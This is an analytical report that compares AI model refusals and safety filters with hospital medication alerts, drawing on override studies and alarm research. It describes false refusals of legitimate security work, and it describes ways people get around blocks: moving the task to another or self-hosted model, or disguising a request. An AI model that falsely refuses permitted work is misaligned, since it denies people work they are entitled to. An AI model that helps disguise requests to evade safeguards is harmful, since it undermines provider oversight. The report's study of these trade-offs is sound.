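# How organizations work around AI model refusals, and what medication alert overrides can teach

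## What model refusals and medication alerts are

A model refusal occurs when an AI system declines a request on safety grounds. A medication alert is a warning that prescribing software shows a clinician about an order, for instance because two drugs interact or the patient has a recorded allergy. Both safeguards interrupt someone in the middle of a task, sometimes when nothing is wrong. Researchers have studied how clinicians respond to such interruptions for more than twenty years. Research on what people do after a model refusal is much newer, though the companies that sell the models now publish a good deal about how refusals work.

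A doctor might order an antidepressant for a patient who already takes another drug that acts on serotonin. The software shows a warning that the combination can cause serotonin syndrome, a toxic reaction. The doctor knows that this patient has taken the two drugs together before without trouble, picks that reason from a list, and continues with the order, all within a few seconds.

Suppose a security analyst whose company has just had a break-in gives an AI model a piece of malware found on a server and asks what it does. An automated filter flags the request as possible help with a cyberattack, and the analyst gets a short notice instead of an explanation, with no option to go ahead anyway. The example is realistic. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, warns security professionals on its *Cyber Verification Program* help page that its filters may interrupt malware analysis.

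### Where a refusal arises

Sometimes the model writes the refusal itself, because its developer trained it to. According to OpenAI's *Trusted access for cyber*, for example, the company trains its models to refuse requests to steal credentials. These refusals are ordinary text and vary a good deal. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models. They sorted the 3,200 responses by what each one delivered, since a model may announce a refusal and then answer anyway, or agree and then not answer. The models complied fully in 17% of cases and partly in another 4%. Most models justified their refusals by saying the request was unethical, and less often by citing a company rule or a lack of ability. Every prompt was labeled "unsafe", so these figures don't show how often models refuse legitimate requests.

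In 2% of cases, no model wrote anything, and an error message showed that a safety filter had stopped the request. Li and colleagues call this "in some ways a maximally bare refusal". It is a classifier block, in which a separate automated filter reads the request or the answer and cuts it off, sometimes partway through a sentence.

Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, written for software developers, lists five categories of classifier block: cyber harm, biological harm, help with building competing AI models, attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning, and other harms. For every category except reasoning extraction, Anthropic notes that benign work can also trigger the filter. Anthropic charges for some requests that it blocks before any output, to make mass probing of its safeguards expensive, but only in categories where it measures few false positives. As of September 2026, those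 categories include biology but not cybersecurity, which implies that the cybersecurity filter our analyst encountered is one of the less accurate ones.

According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the filter checks the user's message along with files, web search results, stored memory and anything else the model reads. An innocent question about a server log can therefore fail because of what an attacker left in the log.

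Companies can easily miss refusals in their own systems. A classifier block reaches the customer's software as a successful response labeled "refusal", so monitoring that looks for errors doesn't detect it. A refusal written by the model has no such label. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, it arrives as standard text, so a person or program has to read the responses to count these refusals.

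When a request is blocked, the system may fall back to another model, usually a less capable one. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* describes this process for one of the company's strongest public models. Requests about offensive hacking techniques go to the older Opus 4.8, and requests in biology and chemistry go to Opus 5. A notice tells the user about the switch, and the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user changes it back. Attempts to extract the model's reasoning from Opus 5 get no fallback. For some of its models, OpenAI may offer the user a retry on a faster and less capable model while an extra safety check runs, and it promises not to switch silently. In both cases, the user may get a good answer, but it doesn't come from the model they asked for.

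The last place a refusal can arise is the account. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, the company may temporarily revoke access to its cyber-capable models if suspicious activity passes certain thresholds. If the customer attaches a separate identifier to each of its users, OpenAI can restrict only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. Otherwise, the whole organization may lose access. A milder measure is to run additional checks on every request from an account, including requests unrelated to security or biology. OpenAI says a notice of such a check does not by itself mean that the user broke any rule.

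Anthropic can also ban an account or put a whole organization on hold, and its *Safeguards warnings and appeals* explains how to appeal either. In April 2026, a company lost more than 60 accounts at once, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude*. Anthropic later restored the accounts, and the only apparent explanation for the loss was a false positive.

Three parties have some say over these outcomes, and their powers are very unequal.

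| Where the refusal arises | The provider controls | The customer's administrator or developer controls | The user controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own answer | Training | Choice of model | Wording |
| Classifier block | Categories, thresholds, and who gets looser filters | Standing instructions that may trip the filter; applications for looser filters; who gets a seat | Wording and attached material |
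| Fallback | Which categories allow it, and which models may answer | In software built on Claude: whether to use it, with up to three models of the customer's choice | In the Claude apps: whether to switch automatically |
| Account restriction | When to impose it and when to lift it | Identifiers for individual users; appeals | Appeals |

Providers offer the looser filters in the table through verified access programs, after checking who the users are and what work they do. OpenAI warns that approval alone does not reduce refusals. Someone must also enable the access for the workspace or project, and users of Codex, the company's coding tool, must have a switch turned on. An analyst at an approved company can therefore get the same block as an unapproved user if someone else has not enabled the access.

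### How prescribing software produces an alert

A medication alert system checks drug orders against a set of rules. *A concise drug alerting rule set for Chinese hospitals* describes a simple version. Pharmacists reviewed medication errors recorded between 2011 and 2013 and wrote rules for 150 widely used and error-prone drugs. When a physician submits an order, the ordering system sends it to a program that checks it against these rules. If a rule matches, the program returns an alert, which the ordering system displays as a warning. The physician then either cancels the order or overrides the alert.

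Other hospitals buy their rules. The emergency department in *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* used a commercial database with monthly updates, and its software checked the drug, dose and route as the physician entered each one. The checks covered ten areas, including allergy, pregnancy, duplicate drugs and interactions, but did not use laboratory results. *Effect of knowledgebase transition of a clinical decision support system* describes what happened when the hospital replaced that database with a cheaper one. The new product covered fewer drugs and had no alerts for duplicates or for drugs unsuited to a patient's disease. As a result, an order that used to trigger a warning might no longer do so, even though its risk had not changed.

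The rules also tend to be crude. *Advancing drug-drug interactions research* explains that interaction software compares pairs of prescribed drugs with a list and typically ignores the patient's age and organ function, so a pair that is dangerous for some patients produces the same warning for all of them. Refusals go wrong in a similar way. When the AI company Hugging Face tried in July 2026 to analyze a break-in with commercial models, the models' filters blocked the work because they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker", according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The commands in an attacker's log look the same whether an attacker or a responder submits them.

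Alerts differ in how easily a clinician can bypass them. A passive notice appears beside the order, and the clinician can ignore it. A soft stop interrupts, but the clinician can override it, sometimes only after giving a reason. The clinician cannot click past a hard stop. *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* adds that some hard stops lift once the clinician takes a substantial step, such as calling a pharmacist.

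Authors use "hard stop" and "soft stop" inconsistently. In *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina*, a hard stop is any alert that the prescriber must respond to before moving on, which would include an alert with a text box that accepts any reason. *Rationale, design, and implementation protocol*, the plan for a trial in primary care, avoids the problem. It describes alerts by whether they interrupt and whether the clinician must either follow them or explain why not. In this report, an alert that accepts any reason is a soft stop, because the prescriber still makes the final decision.

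Because "alert" covers such different things, figures for alerts mean little unless the reader knows which kind the researchers counted. Medication alerts are also distinct from bedside monitor alarms. Xie, Liu and He (2026), in *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, insist on treating the two separately because a monitor alarm comes from a sensor on the patient and calls for a different response.

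### Overrides, false refusals and workarounds

Clinicians override an alert when they go ahead with an order despite it. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* points out that many overrides are appropriate because the clinician knows something that isn't in the record. In other cases, the clinician keeps the drug but follows the alert's advice. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, a study of interaction alerts in primary care, the most common reason for an override was "will monitor as recommended", which prescribers chose in 43.9% of 496 cases. An override counts as appropriate if expert reviewers later judge it clinically justified. Only that kind of review can separate good overrides from bad ones, so the override rate alone (the share of displayed alerts that clinicians override) doesn't show how many were appropriate.

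*Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* quotes a definition of alert fatigue as a decline in a physician's response to a type of alert over repeated exposure. Because this definition describes a change over time, neither a single override nor a high override rate in one month is evidence of fatigue. A clinician who dismissed nine out of ten warnings on the first day and still does so a year later has not become fatigued in this sense, and the reason for the overrides may be that the warnings are poor. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) states in its primer on alert fatigue that the vast majority of alerts from ordering systems are clinically inconsequential and that clinicians should ignore them in most cases. It warns that clinicians then ignore the serious ones as well.

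For AI models, the corresponding question is whether the refusal was right. Sanctioned work is work that the user's organization has authorized and the law permits. A false refusal is the refusal of a legitimate request that the provider's rules allow. Refusing sanctioned work is often a false refusal, as in the case of the analyst with the malware, but not always. For example, a company might lawfully ask its engineers to use Claude to build a competing model. Anthropic's commercial terms restrict this, so a refusal would be correct under the provider's rules even though the employer had approved the work.

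A workaround gets a task done by avoiding a safeguard instead of satisfying it. Hospital research uses the word more broadly. *Nurses' workarounds in acute healthcare settings* counts any behavior that gets around or temporarily fixes a block in the flow of work, and notes that some authors group workarounds with errors and violations while others see them as improvisation or even innovation. *Workarounds Emerging From Electronic Health Record System Usage* calls workarounds double-edged and includes overrides among them. One of its examples is a physician who deliberately orders the wrong drug so that the alert will suggest the right one. For a comparison with AI, it is better to keep overrides separate, because the software's designers included them on purpose.

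Rewording a refused request can be either a clarification or a workaround. OpenAI suggests that users whose allowed requests are blocked try again with a narrower scope and a clear defensive purpose, but cautions that new wording does not change whether a request is allowed. An analyst who asks about malware and adds that it came from the company's own server gives the filter better information. Disguising the malware as something else is a workaround, even when the task is just as legitimate.

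### The logged override and the unlogged workaround

A medication alert usually includes an option to override it, and the software records when someone does. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* follows an earlier study by the same team, which used such logs and counted an override whenever an alert appeared and the order did not change. A hospital can therefore count its overrides, see which rules cause them, and ask experts to review the patients' charts.

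The log records overrides better than it records the reasons for them. Among the 496 overrides in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, prescribers gave the reason as "other" in 98 and typed an explanation in only 18. A delayed override can also look like agreement in the log. For *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, the team that had worked from log data checked alerts that physicians had apparently obeyed, and found that many of the physicians had entered the same prescription again later. They therefore counted an identical order within 48 hours as an override. They could find those orders because the second prescription went through the same system as the first.

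A refusal usually has no such button. The nearest equivalent to an override is to take the task to another company's model or to one that the organization runs itself. Hugging Face did the latter with an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. The providers whose filters had blocked the work could see their own refusals but not the analysis that followed, because it ran on machines they couldn't observe. Outsiders know about it because Hugging Face chose to publish an account.

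Fallback is a partial exception, since it keeps the second attempt in the same system. The response Anthropic returns lists both the model that declined and the one that answered, and the company advises developers to count refusals and fallback answers separately and track the difference. OpenAI asks users whose authorized work it repeatedly blocks to report the exact message, the time and a short description of the task. This takes far more effort than clicking "override", so these reports are unlikely to be a fair sample of the refusals that caused trouble. The provider's records show a refused request and then nothing, whether the analyst gives up or finishes the job an hour later on a competitor's model.

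## Why people stop heeding warnings that are usually wrong

A system that warns of rare dangers has to sort cases into dangerous and harmless on imperfect evidence. Signal detection theory, the usual way to describe this task, defines four outcomes. A hit is a warning about a real danger, and a miss is a real danger without a warning. A false alarm is a warning about something harmless, and a correct rejection is no warning about something harmless. The detector in effect gives each case a score and warns when the score passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches more real dangers but causes more false alarms, and a higher one does the reverse, so reducing both misses and false alarms requires a better detector.

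Designers of safety systems usually set the warning threshold very low so that the system misses as few critical events as possible. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes this as a fail-safe approach. Because the system warns at the slightest deviation, most of its warnings are false.

### How rare dangers make most warnings false

The positive predictive value of a warning is the share of warnings that are correct, or hits divided by all warnings. It depends on three quantities. The base rate *b* is the share of all cases that are dangerous. The sensitivity *s* is the share of dangerous cases that trigger a warning, and the false-positive rate *f* is the share of harmless cases that do. Out of *N* cases, *bN* are dangerous and produce *sbN* hits, while the other (1 − *b*)*N* are harmless and produce *f*(1 − *b*)*N* false alarms. *N*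 cancels, which leaves:

positive predictive value = *sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

The first example is an invented hospital where 20 of every 1,000 drug orders are harmful. Its software catches 90% of the harmful orders and wrongly flags 20% of the harmless ones. The second is an invented AI provider that receives a million requests, 100 of them harmful. Its filter catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless ones. The last column shows the same filter after engineers cut its false-positive rate to 0.1%.

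| | Drug orders | Requests, 1% false positives | Requests, 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Harmful cases | 20 | 100 | 100 |
| Correct warnings or refusals | 18 | 95 | 95 |
| False warnings or refusals | 196 | 9,999 | about 1,000 |
| Share correct | 8.4% | 0.94% | about 8.7% |
| False ones for each correct one | about 11 | about 105 | about 10.5 |

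The provider's filter is a much better detector than the hospital's software. It catches a larger share of harmful cases and wrongly flags a far smaller share of harmless ones. Yet its refusals are about nine times less likely to be correct than the hospital's alerts, because harmful requests are 200 times rarer than harmful orders. Even a tenfold cut in the filter's false positives would only make its refusals as likely to be correct as those alerts. The filter could wrongly block no more than about one harmless request in 10,500 if half of its refusals were to be correct. The provider could therefore truthfully report that its filter lets 99% of harmless requests through, even though 99% of its refusals were mistakes.

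This is an old problem in alarm design. *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (Getty, Swets and colleagues, 1995) points out that even very sensitive detectors often have a low positive predictive value.

### Ignoring, matching and checking

After many false alarms, people respond slowly to later ones or stop responding at all. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, studied it with 56 students who ran a simulated chemical plant. An alarm flagged containers of faulty product while the students also did mental arithmetic. The detector never changed: it caught 80% of faulty containers and wrongly flagged 40% of good ones. The researchers varied only the number of faulty containers, so that 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of a student's alarms were correct. (By the formula above,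 this means that between about 5% and 82% of containers were faulty.)

When at least 70% of alarms were correct, students acted on almost all of them. When only 10% were correct, students acted on about 16% of them by the second half of the session. Of the 35 students whose alarms were correct half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of them. They chose well under the experiment's rules, because they had no way to check a container and lost the same two points for wrongly ignoring an alarm as for wrongly obeying one. Ignoring alarms also left more time for the arithmetic, which earned points too.

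Bliss, Gilson and Deaton found a different pattern in an earlier experiment, *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (1995), in which 138 students received alarms that were correct 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability; for example, they answered roughly half of the alarms when half were correct. About 10% answered all or none. When most alarms are false, matching leads to more wrong decisions than ignoring them all. If 30% of alarms are correct and nothing distinguishes them from the false ones, a person who ignores every alarm makes the right decision 70% of the time, while a person who answers a random 30% is right only 58% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7).

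The average response rates in the chemical plant also looked like matching until Manzey and colleagues examined individual students. Besides the 16 who ignored nearly every alarm, another 16 answered some of them, generally more than matching would predict, and three answered them all. Averages can hide similar differences in hospitals. An override rate of 90% could mean that every doctor dismisses nine alerts in ten, or that nine doctors in ten dismiss every alert while the rest read them carefully.

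The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared when students could check whether an alarm was correct. In a second experiment with 80 students, a check took about eight seconds and always gave the right answer. Even students who knew that 90% of their alarms were false checked most of them, and they made the right decision about 98% of the time. But checking reduced output on the arithmetic task. Students whose alarms were correct half the time or less completed an average of about 61 orders, compared with 75 in the first experiment. Lengthening the check to about 14 seconds made little difference. But when students had a third simultaneous task, those with the least reliable alarms went back to ignoring most of them.

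These results suggest that people ignore unreliable alarms mainly when they can't check them or are too busy to. A doctor can usually check an alert against the chart, but often has little time. The laboratory pattern doesn't hold everywhere. In the driving experiments of *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants ignored both the more and less reliable warnings. The article also cites other simulator studies in which drivers complied about equally often despite different false-alarm rates.

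### Trusting the alarm and trusting the silence

Alarm researchers distinguish compliance, which means acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which means taking no precautions while it is silent. In principle, compliance should depend on how often alarms are correct, and reliance on how often silence is correct. These two rates can differ greatly. In the invented hospital, 92% of the alerts are wrong, but only two of the 786 orders that pass without an alert are harmful, so silence is correct 99.7% of the time.

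False alarms may damage both kinds of trust. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) had 32 students track a moving target while watching a hard-to-read gauge. One group had an aid that raised 32 false alarms in 80 trials but never missed a failure. Another group's aid missed 32 of 40 failures but never raised a false alarm. The students knew which kind of error to expect, so those with the first aid could safely have ignored the gauge whenever the aid was silent. Yet even on trials with no alarm and no failure, they tracked the target worse than students with a perfect aid, which suggests that they kept looking at the gauge. The researchers concluded that false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, while misses reduced only reliance.

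Manzey and colleagues found no such spillover. Their students left unflagged containers alone when silence was usually right, however many false alarms they had seen. But Manzey's team did not design its experiments to test this, and Dixon and colleagues had only about eight people in each group, so the question is open. If the spillover is real, clinicians in a hospital with too many alerts give less attention to the correct ones and also lose time double-checking safe orders that raised no alert.

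### Habit and overload

Clinicians who have closed the same window thousands of times may no longer be deciding what to do about each alert, although all of these accounts assume they are. Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026) call this "automatism" in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*. They examined about 101,000 allergy alerts from one year at a large hospital in Alabama. Prescribers overrode nearly all of them, and the rate hardly changed with the content of the alert. It was 98.5% when the recorded reaction was potentially life-threatening and 98.9% when it was not. It was also almost the same whether or not the patient had received the drug before, although earlier treatment without trouble is one of the best reasons to override. Physicians told the researchers informally that they often anticipate false alerts and pick a meaningless reason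 for overriding them, such as the default.

We would expect such flat rates if nobody read the alerts, but they could also arise if clinicians read them and found nearly all of them wrong. Only 9.7% of the alerts concerned the exact drug recorded as the cause of the allergy, and the rest concerned related drugs. Masud and colleagues say that automatism remains underexplored.

Overload is a rival explanation to habit. If clinicians dismiss alerts because they have too much to do, they should pay more attention in a quiet hour, and their attention should recover soon after the hospital removes some of the alerts or some of the work. Habit comes from repetition, so a clinician acting out of habit would dismiss a familiar alert just as quickly on a quiet night, and would keep doing so for some time after most of the false alerts had gone. A new kind of alert, or one that required a different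 action, should break the habit but would not help an overloaded clinician.

The chemical plant experiments support the overload explanation, since one additional task brought the cry-wolf effect back within a single session, probably too soon for a strong habit to form. The Alabama data suggest habit, but the researchers did not compare busy hours with quiet ones. The term "alert fatigue" doesn't distinguish between the two explanations. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (Alruwaili, Ugwu and Ugwu, 2026) applies it both to high override rates and to a shift from deliberate thinking to mental shortcuts.

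### Why the organization does not find out

A prescriber can override most alerts and carry on, but someone who meets a hard stop or a model refusal still has the task to finish. Research on workarounds covers what people do next.

Tucker and Edmondson (2003), in *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures*, analyzed 239 hours of observation of 26 nurses at nine hospitals, most of which had a reputation for excellent nursing. The observers recorded 166 occasions when something a nurse needed was missing or something got in the way. In 93% of these cases, the nurse found what was needed and returned to the patient without telling anyone about the problem. One night nurse who ran out of clean linen took several sets from another unit, which left that unit short. Nurses spent an average of 33 minutes per eight-hour shift coping with such failures.

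The nurses used quick fixes because these let them look after the patient in front of them, and most of those interviewed found this satisfying. Reporting the fault would have taken time they didn't have, and 70% of those interviewed believed their manager expected them to manage on their own. But because every fix worked, managers didn't hear about the faults, the causes remained, and the faults recurred. Tucker and Edmondson conclude that a hospital that wants to learn should value the "noisy complainer" over the employee who copes quietly.

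*Theory of Workarounds* (Alter, 2014) covers both accidental obstacles, such as the linen shortage, and safeguards that block people on purpose. In Alter's account, a person who meets an obstacle thinks of possible ways past it, which depend on what the person knows. The person then weighs the effort, the benefit, the chance of being noticed and any ethical doubts, and either picks a way or gives up. A workaround improvised in seconds or minutes can become routine within days or weeks, and over months or years the organization may build it into its official procedures. Alter cites a study of five nursing homes whose software blocked excessive doses. Staff often got around the block by entering the same drug several times until the entries added up to the full dose, instead of discussing the order with the pharmacist or physician, which might have caught a mistake.

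Alter adjusted the theory until it fitted the examples in the literature, so those examples can't also be used to test it. Ejnefjäll and Ågerfalk (2019), in *Conceptualizing Workarounds*, add that inconsistent use of the word "workaround" puts some of the theoretical conclusions in doubt. The theory is more useful for deciding what to ask about a workaround than for predicting one.

*The Impact of Workaround Difficulty on Frontline Employees' Response to Operational Failures* (Tucker, 2016) provides stronger evidence that effort affects whether people follow rules. In a laboratory experiment, nurses had to give medication without knowing that two of the supplies they needed were missing. Half worked close to a pharmacy that had the supplies, and half worked far from it. All of them had risky substitutes at hand that hospital policy did not allow. The nurses far from the pharmacy were more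 likely to suggest an improvement, but less likely to solve the problem within the rules. In a second experiment, nurses far from the pharmacy were more likely to stay within the rules if they had easy access to the person responsible for the process.

If the same holds for AI refusals, an employer that makes other models hard to reach will hear more about refusals, but may also push staff into riskier workarounds unless it gives them someone to contact. If other models are easy to reach, the employer may not hear about refusals at all. When the security analyst finishes the malware report on another model without telling anyone, the manager sees only a finished report and has no reason to apply for looser filters.

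### When a mostly false warning is still worth heeding

A warning that is usually wrong can still be useful if missing a real problem does far more harm than responding to a false alarm. For the students in the first chemical plant experiment, such a warning was close to useless, because both kinds of mistake carried the same penalty.

Let *p* be the positive predictive value, *M* the cost of ignoring a correct warning and *F* the cost of obeying a false one. Ignoring a warning costs *pM* on average, and obeying it costs (1 − *p*)*F*. Obeying is therefore better when

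*pM* > (1 − *p*)*F*, or equivalently *M*/*F* > (1 − *p*)/*p*.

The right-hand side of the second version is the number of false warnings for each correct one. In the invented hospital, a prescriber should obey the alerts if ignoring a correct one is more than about 11 times as bad as obeying a false one. A two-minute call to the pharmacist that might prevent a week in intensive care easily passes this test, even though 11 of every 12 alerts are false. For the invented AI filter, ignoring a correct warning has to be more than about 105 times as bad, which is plausible for help with a biological weapon but much less so for an explanation of common malware. Some industries don't leave this calculation to the person on duty. Manzey and colleagues note that airline pilots normally have to respond to every warning from their collision-avoidance system, however often it is wrong.

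People can also check a warning before deciding whether to heed it. If the check shows whether the warning is correct, it is better than ignoring the warning whenever the burden of checking, *K*, is less than *pM*. At the invented hospital, looking at the chart is worthwhile if the harm from ignoring a correct alert would be more than about 12 times the burden of looking.

For the designer, the condition is stricter, because a correct warning helps only if it prevents the harm. If *q* is the share of correct warnings that do so, the benefit shrinks from *pM* to *qpM*. If prescribers override nine out of ten correct alerts, the required ratio rises from about 11 to about 109, even if each false alert does no more harm than before. A detector that catches fewer harmful orders can therefore prevent more of them if prescribers heed it more often. Software that catches 90% of 20 harmful orders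 prevents 1.8 of them if prescribers heed a tenth of its correct alerts. Software that catches 60% prevents six if they heed half. With a refusal, *q* falls whenever a blocked attacker gets the same help elsewhere. If half of them do, the filter's required ratio doubles to about 210.

The formula also assumes that the same person bears the consequences of both a miss and a false alarm. In a hospital this is roughly true, since the prescriber who loses time to a false alert is also responsible for the patient whom a correct one protects. With an AI model, a miss may harm strangers, such as the victims of a cyberattack, while the analyst bears the consequences of a false refusal. The analyst also knows that this request is legitimate, so for the analyst *p* is close to zero whatever its value across all users. The provider can therefore be right to refuse even though the analyst is right to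 see no benefit in the refusal. A more accurate filter would make this conflict rarer, but where it still occurs, it lasts until the provider learns that the request is legitimate.

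## How often medication alerts are overridden, and how often rightly

Hospital researchers have studied how often clinicians override medication alerts, and how often they are right to, mainly in two ways. The first is to calculate the override rate from the ordering system's log, which takes little effort and can cover millions of alerts in one study. The second is to have clinicians read the charts behind a sample of overrides and judge whether each one was justified.

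Chart reviewers first agree on criteria for each kind of alert. For a kidney alert, they might ask whether the patient's kidney function was stable over the past six months. Two reviewers usually judge each case, and a third settles disagreements. Researchers report how well the first two agree as kappa, which is 0 if they agree no more often than chance and 1 if they always agree. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies and found very high kappas, from 0.79 to 0.97. A high kappa means only that the reviewers applied their criteria in the same way, and the criteria could still be too strict or too lenient.

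Physicians sometimes appear in the log to obey an alert but override it later, and counting these delayed overrides can raise the override rate considerably. An early log study in a Seoul emergency department found an override rate of 61.9%. The same team (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022, *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*) then checked the charts for 382 alerts, of which the log showed 200 as overridden and 182 as obeyed. Counting delayed overrides raised the total overridden to 355, so physicians had later overridden at least 155 of the 182. The resulting rate of 92.9% is too high for the whole department, because the team drew its sample from 20 alerts that physicians often overrode.

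Bell, Garfield and colleagues (2018) watched prescribers at work on three cardiology wards in an English hospital for *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing*. The prescribers overrode 69% of 199 alerts.

### Rates across hospitals and kinds of alert

In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, average override rates ranged from 46.2% to 96.2%, and reviewers judged between 29.4% and 100% of overrides appropriate. Both rates varied by type of alert.

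| Kind of alert | Override rate | Share of overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46% to 95% | 63.4% to 100% |
| Drug interaction | 56.3% to 95.6% | 0% to 95% |
| Dose | 82% to 96.8% | 43.9% to 88.8% |
| Drug unsuited to older patients | 2.1% to 87.1% | 14.3% to 57% |
| Kidney function | 74.4% to 97.1% | 27% to 87.5% |

Some of the extreme figures come from unusual samples, and a study's override rate also depends on which alerts are counted. *Overriding Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Villa Zapata, Subbian and colleagues, 2022) reports that one study included only 15 overrides of interaction alerts, none of them appropriate. The lowest average override rate, 46.2%, comes from a study of hospital inpatients led by Karen Nanji. Becker's Hospital Review gives that study's rate as 73.3%, but only for allergy, interaction and duplicate-drug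 alerts.

A more recent review, *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025), pooled 44 studies and estimated an average override rate of 79.8% for interaction alerts (95% confidence interval for the average, 73.0% to 86.7%). Rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%, so the average is a poor guide to any particular hospital. The share of overrides that reviewers judged inappropriate varied even more, from 3.2% to over 90%.

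Villa Zapata and colleagues offer several explanations for the spread in override rates. Researchers define overrides differently, and hospitals disagree about which interactions are serious enough for an alert. Many studies are also short. Half of the 34 in their review collected data for less than a year, and the shortest lasted four days.

### Two kinds of alert in the same clinics

Two studies avoid most of these differences because they cover the same 36 Boston-area primary care practices, using the same software, from 2009 to 2011. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* is about alerts for drug interactions. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* (Cho, Slight and colleagues, 2014) covers alerts for drugs that are risky for patients with weak kidneys.

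The practices' parent organization had already spent years removing unimportant interaction rules, and had kept about 5,000 in three levels. Life-threatening interactions triggered a hard stop, and the mildest ones produced a passive notice. The researchers studied the middle level, where interactions likely to cause serious injury triggered a soft stop that prompted prescribers for a reason. Prescribers overrode 60.2% of 24,849 such alerts, a low rate compared with other hospitals.

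For the chart review, the researchers randomly picked eight overrides from each of the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates, 496 in all. They judged 338 of these (68.2%) appropriate. Of the 158 inappropriate overrides, 45 involved combining drugs that can cause a sharp fall in blood pressure, and 34 involved a raised risk of serotonin syndrome. Because the sample came only from prescribers who overrode alerts most often, the share of appropriate overrides may differ among other prescribers.

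The kidney alerts depended on an estimate of how quickly a patient's kidneys clear creatinine, a waste product. If the rate was below 50 milliliters per minute and the prescriber ordered a drug on the list, the software suggested a different dose or drug. Prescribers overrode 78.2% of 4,120 alerts. Cho and colleagues reviewed 289 of the overrides and judged 85, or 29.4%, appropriate. In most of those 85 cases, the patient's kidney function had dipped temporarily or was close to the cutoff.

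At the same clinics, overrides of interaction alerts were judged appropriate much more often than overrides of kidney alerts. Cho and colleagues suggest that the rules for kidney patients are relatively clear, so a reviewer can compare a laboratory value with a known limit. Whether two interacting drugs are acceptable together depends more on how closely someone watches the patient, so an override is easier to justify.

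Another comparison suggests that the reviewers' standards matter at least as much. Nanji's team also studied outpatients over the same three years, and Poly and colleagues list the team's results for eight kinds of alert. Prescribers overrode 52.6% of alerts overall. Reviewers found 92% of allergy overrides appropriate, but only 12% of interaction overrides and 12% of kidney overrides. The override rate for interactions was 60.2%, the same as in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, so the two studies probably drew on the same alerts. Yet reviewers approved only 12% of interaction overrides in Nanji's study, compared with 68.2% in the other. Sampling is unlikely to explain the gap, since a sample of the heaviest overriders should, if anything, have a lower share of appropriate overrides. The reviewers more likely used different criteria. A figure for appropriate overrides is therefore hard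 to interpret without knowing the criteria, and the wide ranges in the reviews partly reflect differences in what each team accepted as appropriate.

The share of allergy overrides judged appropriate also varies from place to place. PSNet (2019), AHRQ's patient safety site, summarizes a study of more than 150,000 allergy warnings in one American health system. Clinicians overrode 81% of the warnings for inpatients and 77% for outpatients, and independent reviewers judged more than 96% of these overrides appropriate. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) reports that only 23 of 37 allergy overrides (62%) in two Saudi hospitals were judged appropriate. A hospital that switched off its allergy alerts because of the American result could be making a mistake.

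### What the stated reasons show

According to Poly and colleagues, the most common reasons for overrides are that the prescriber will monitor the patient and that the patient has tolerated the drug before. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) examined 7,098 interaction alerts at another Saudi hospital. "Will monitor as recommended" accounted for 33% of override reasons there, and a promise to adjust the dose accounted for another 27.1%.

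When a prescriber overrides an alert with the reason "will monitor," the patient's chart can show whether the monitoring happened. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* set a time limit for each test, such as three days for methotrexate and two weeks for digoxin. Of 121 otherwise appropriate overrides with this reason, only 43 were followed by the promised monitoring. Prescribers who said they would adjust the dose did so, or monitored the patient suitably, in 21 of 35 cases. Across all reasons, prescribers carried out the intended action after 214 of the 338 appropriate overrides. If an override counts as justified only when the promised care follows, the share of justified overrides in the sample falls from 68% to 43%. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because some patients may have had their tests outside the health system.

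Staff physicians, the most senior group, carried out the intended action in 47% of their appropriate overrides, compared with 75% for everyone else. The study did not establish why, but staff physicians may have been busier or less convinced that the tests were necessary.

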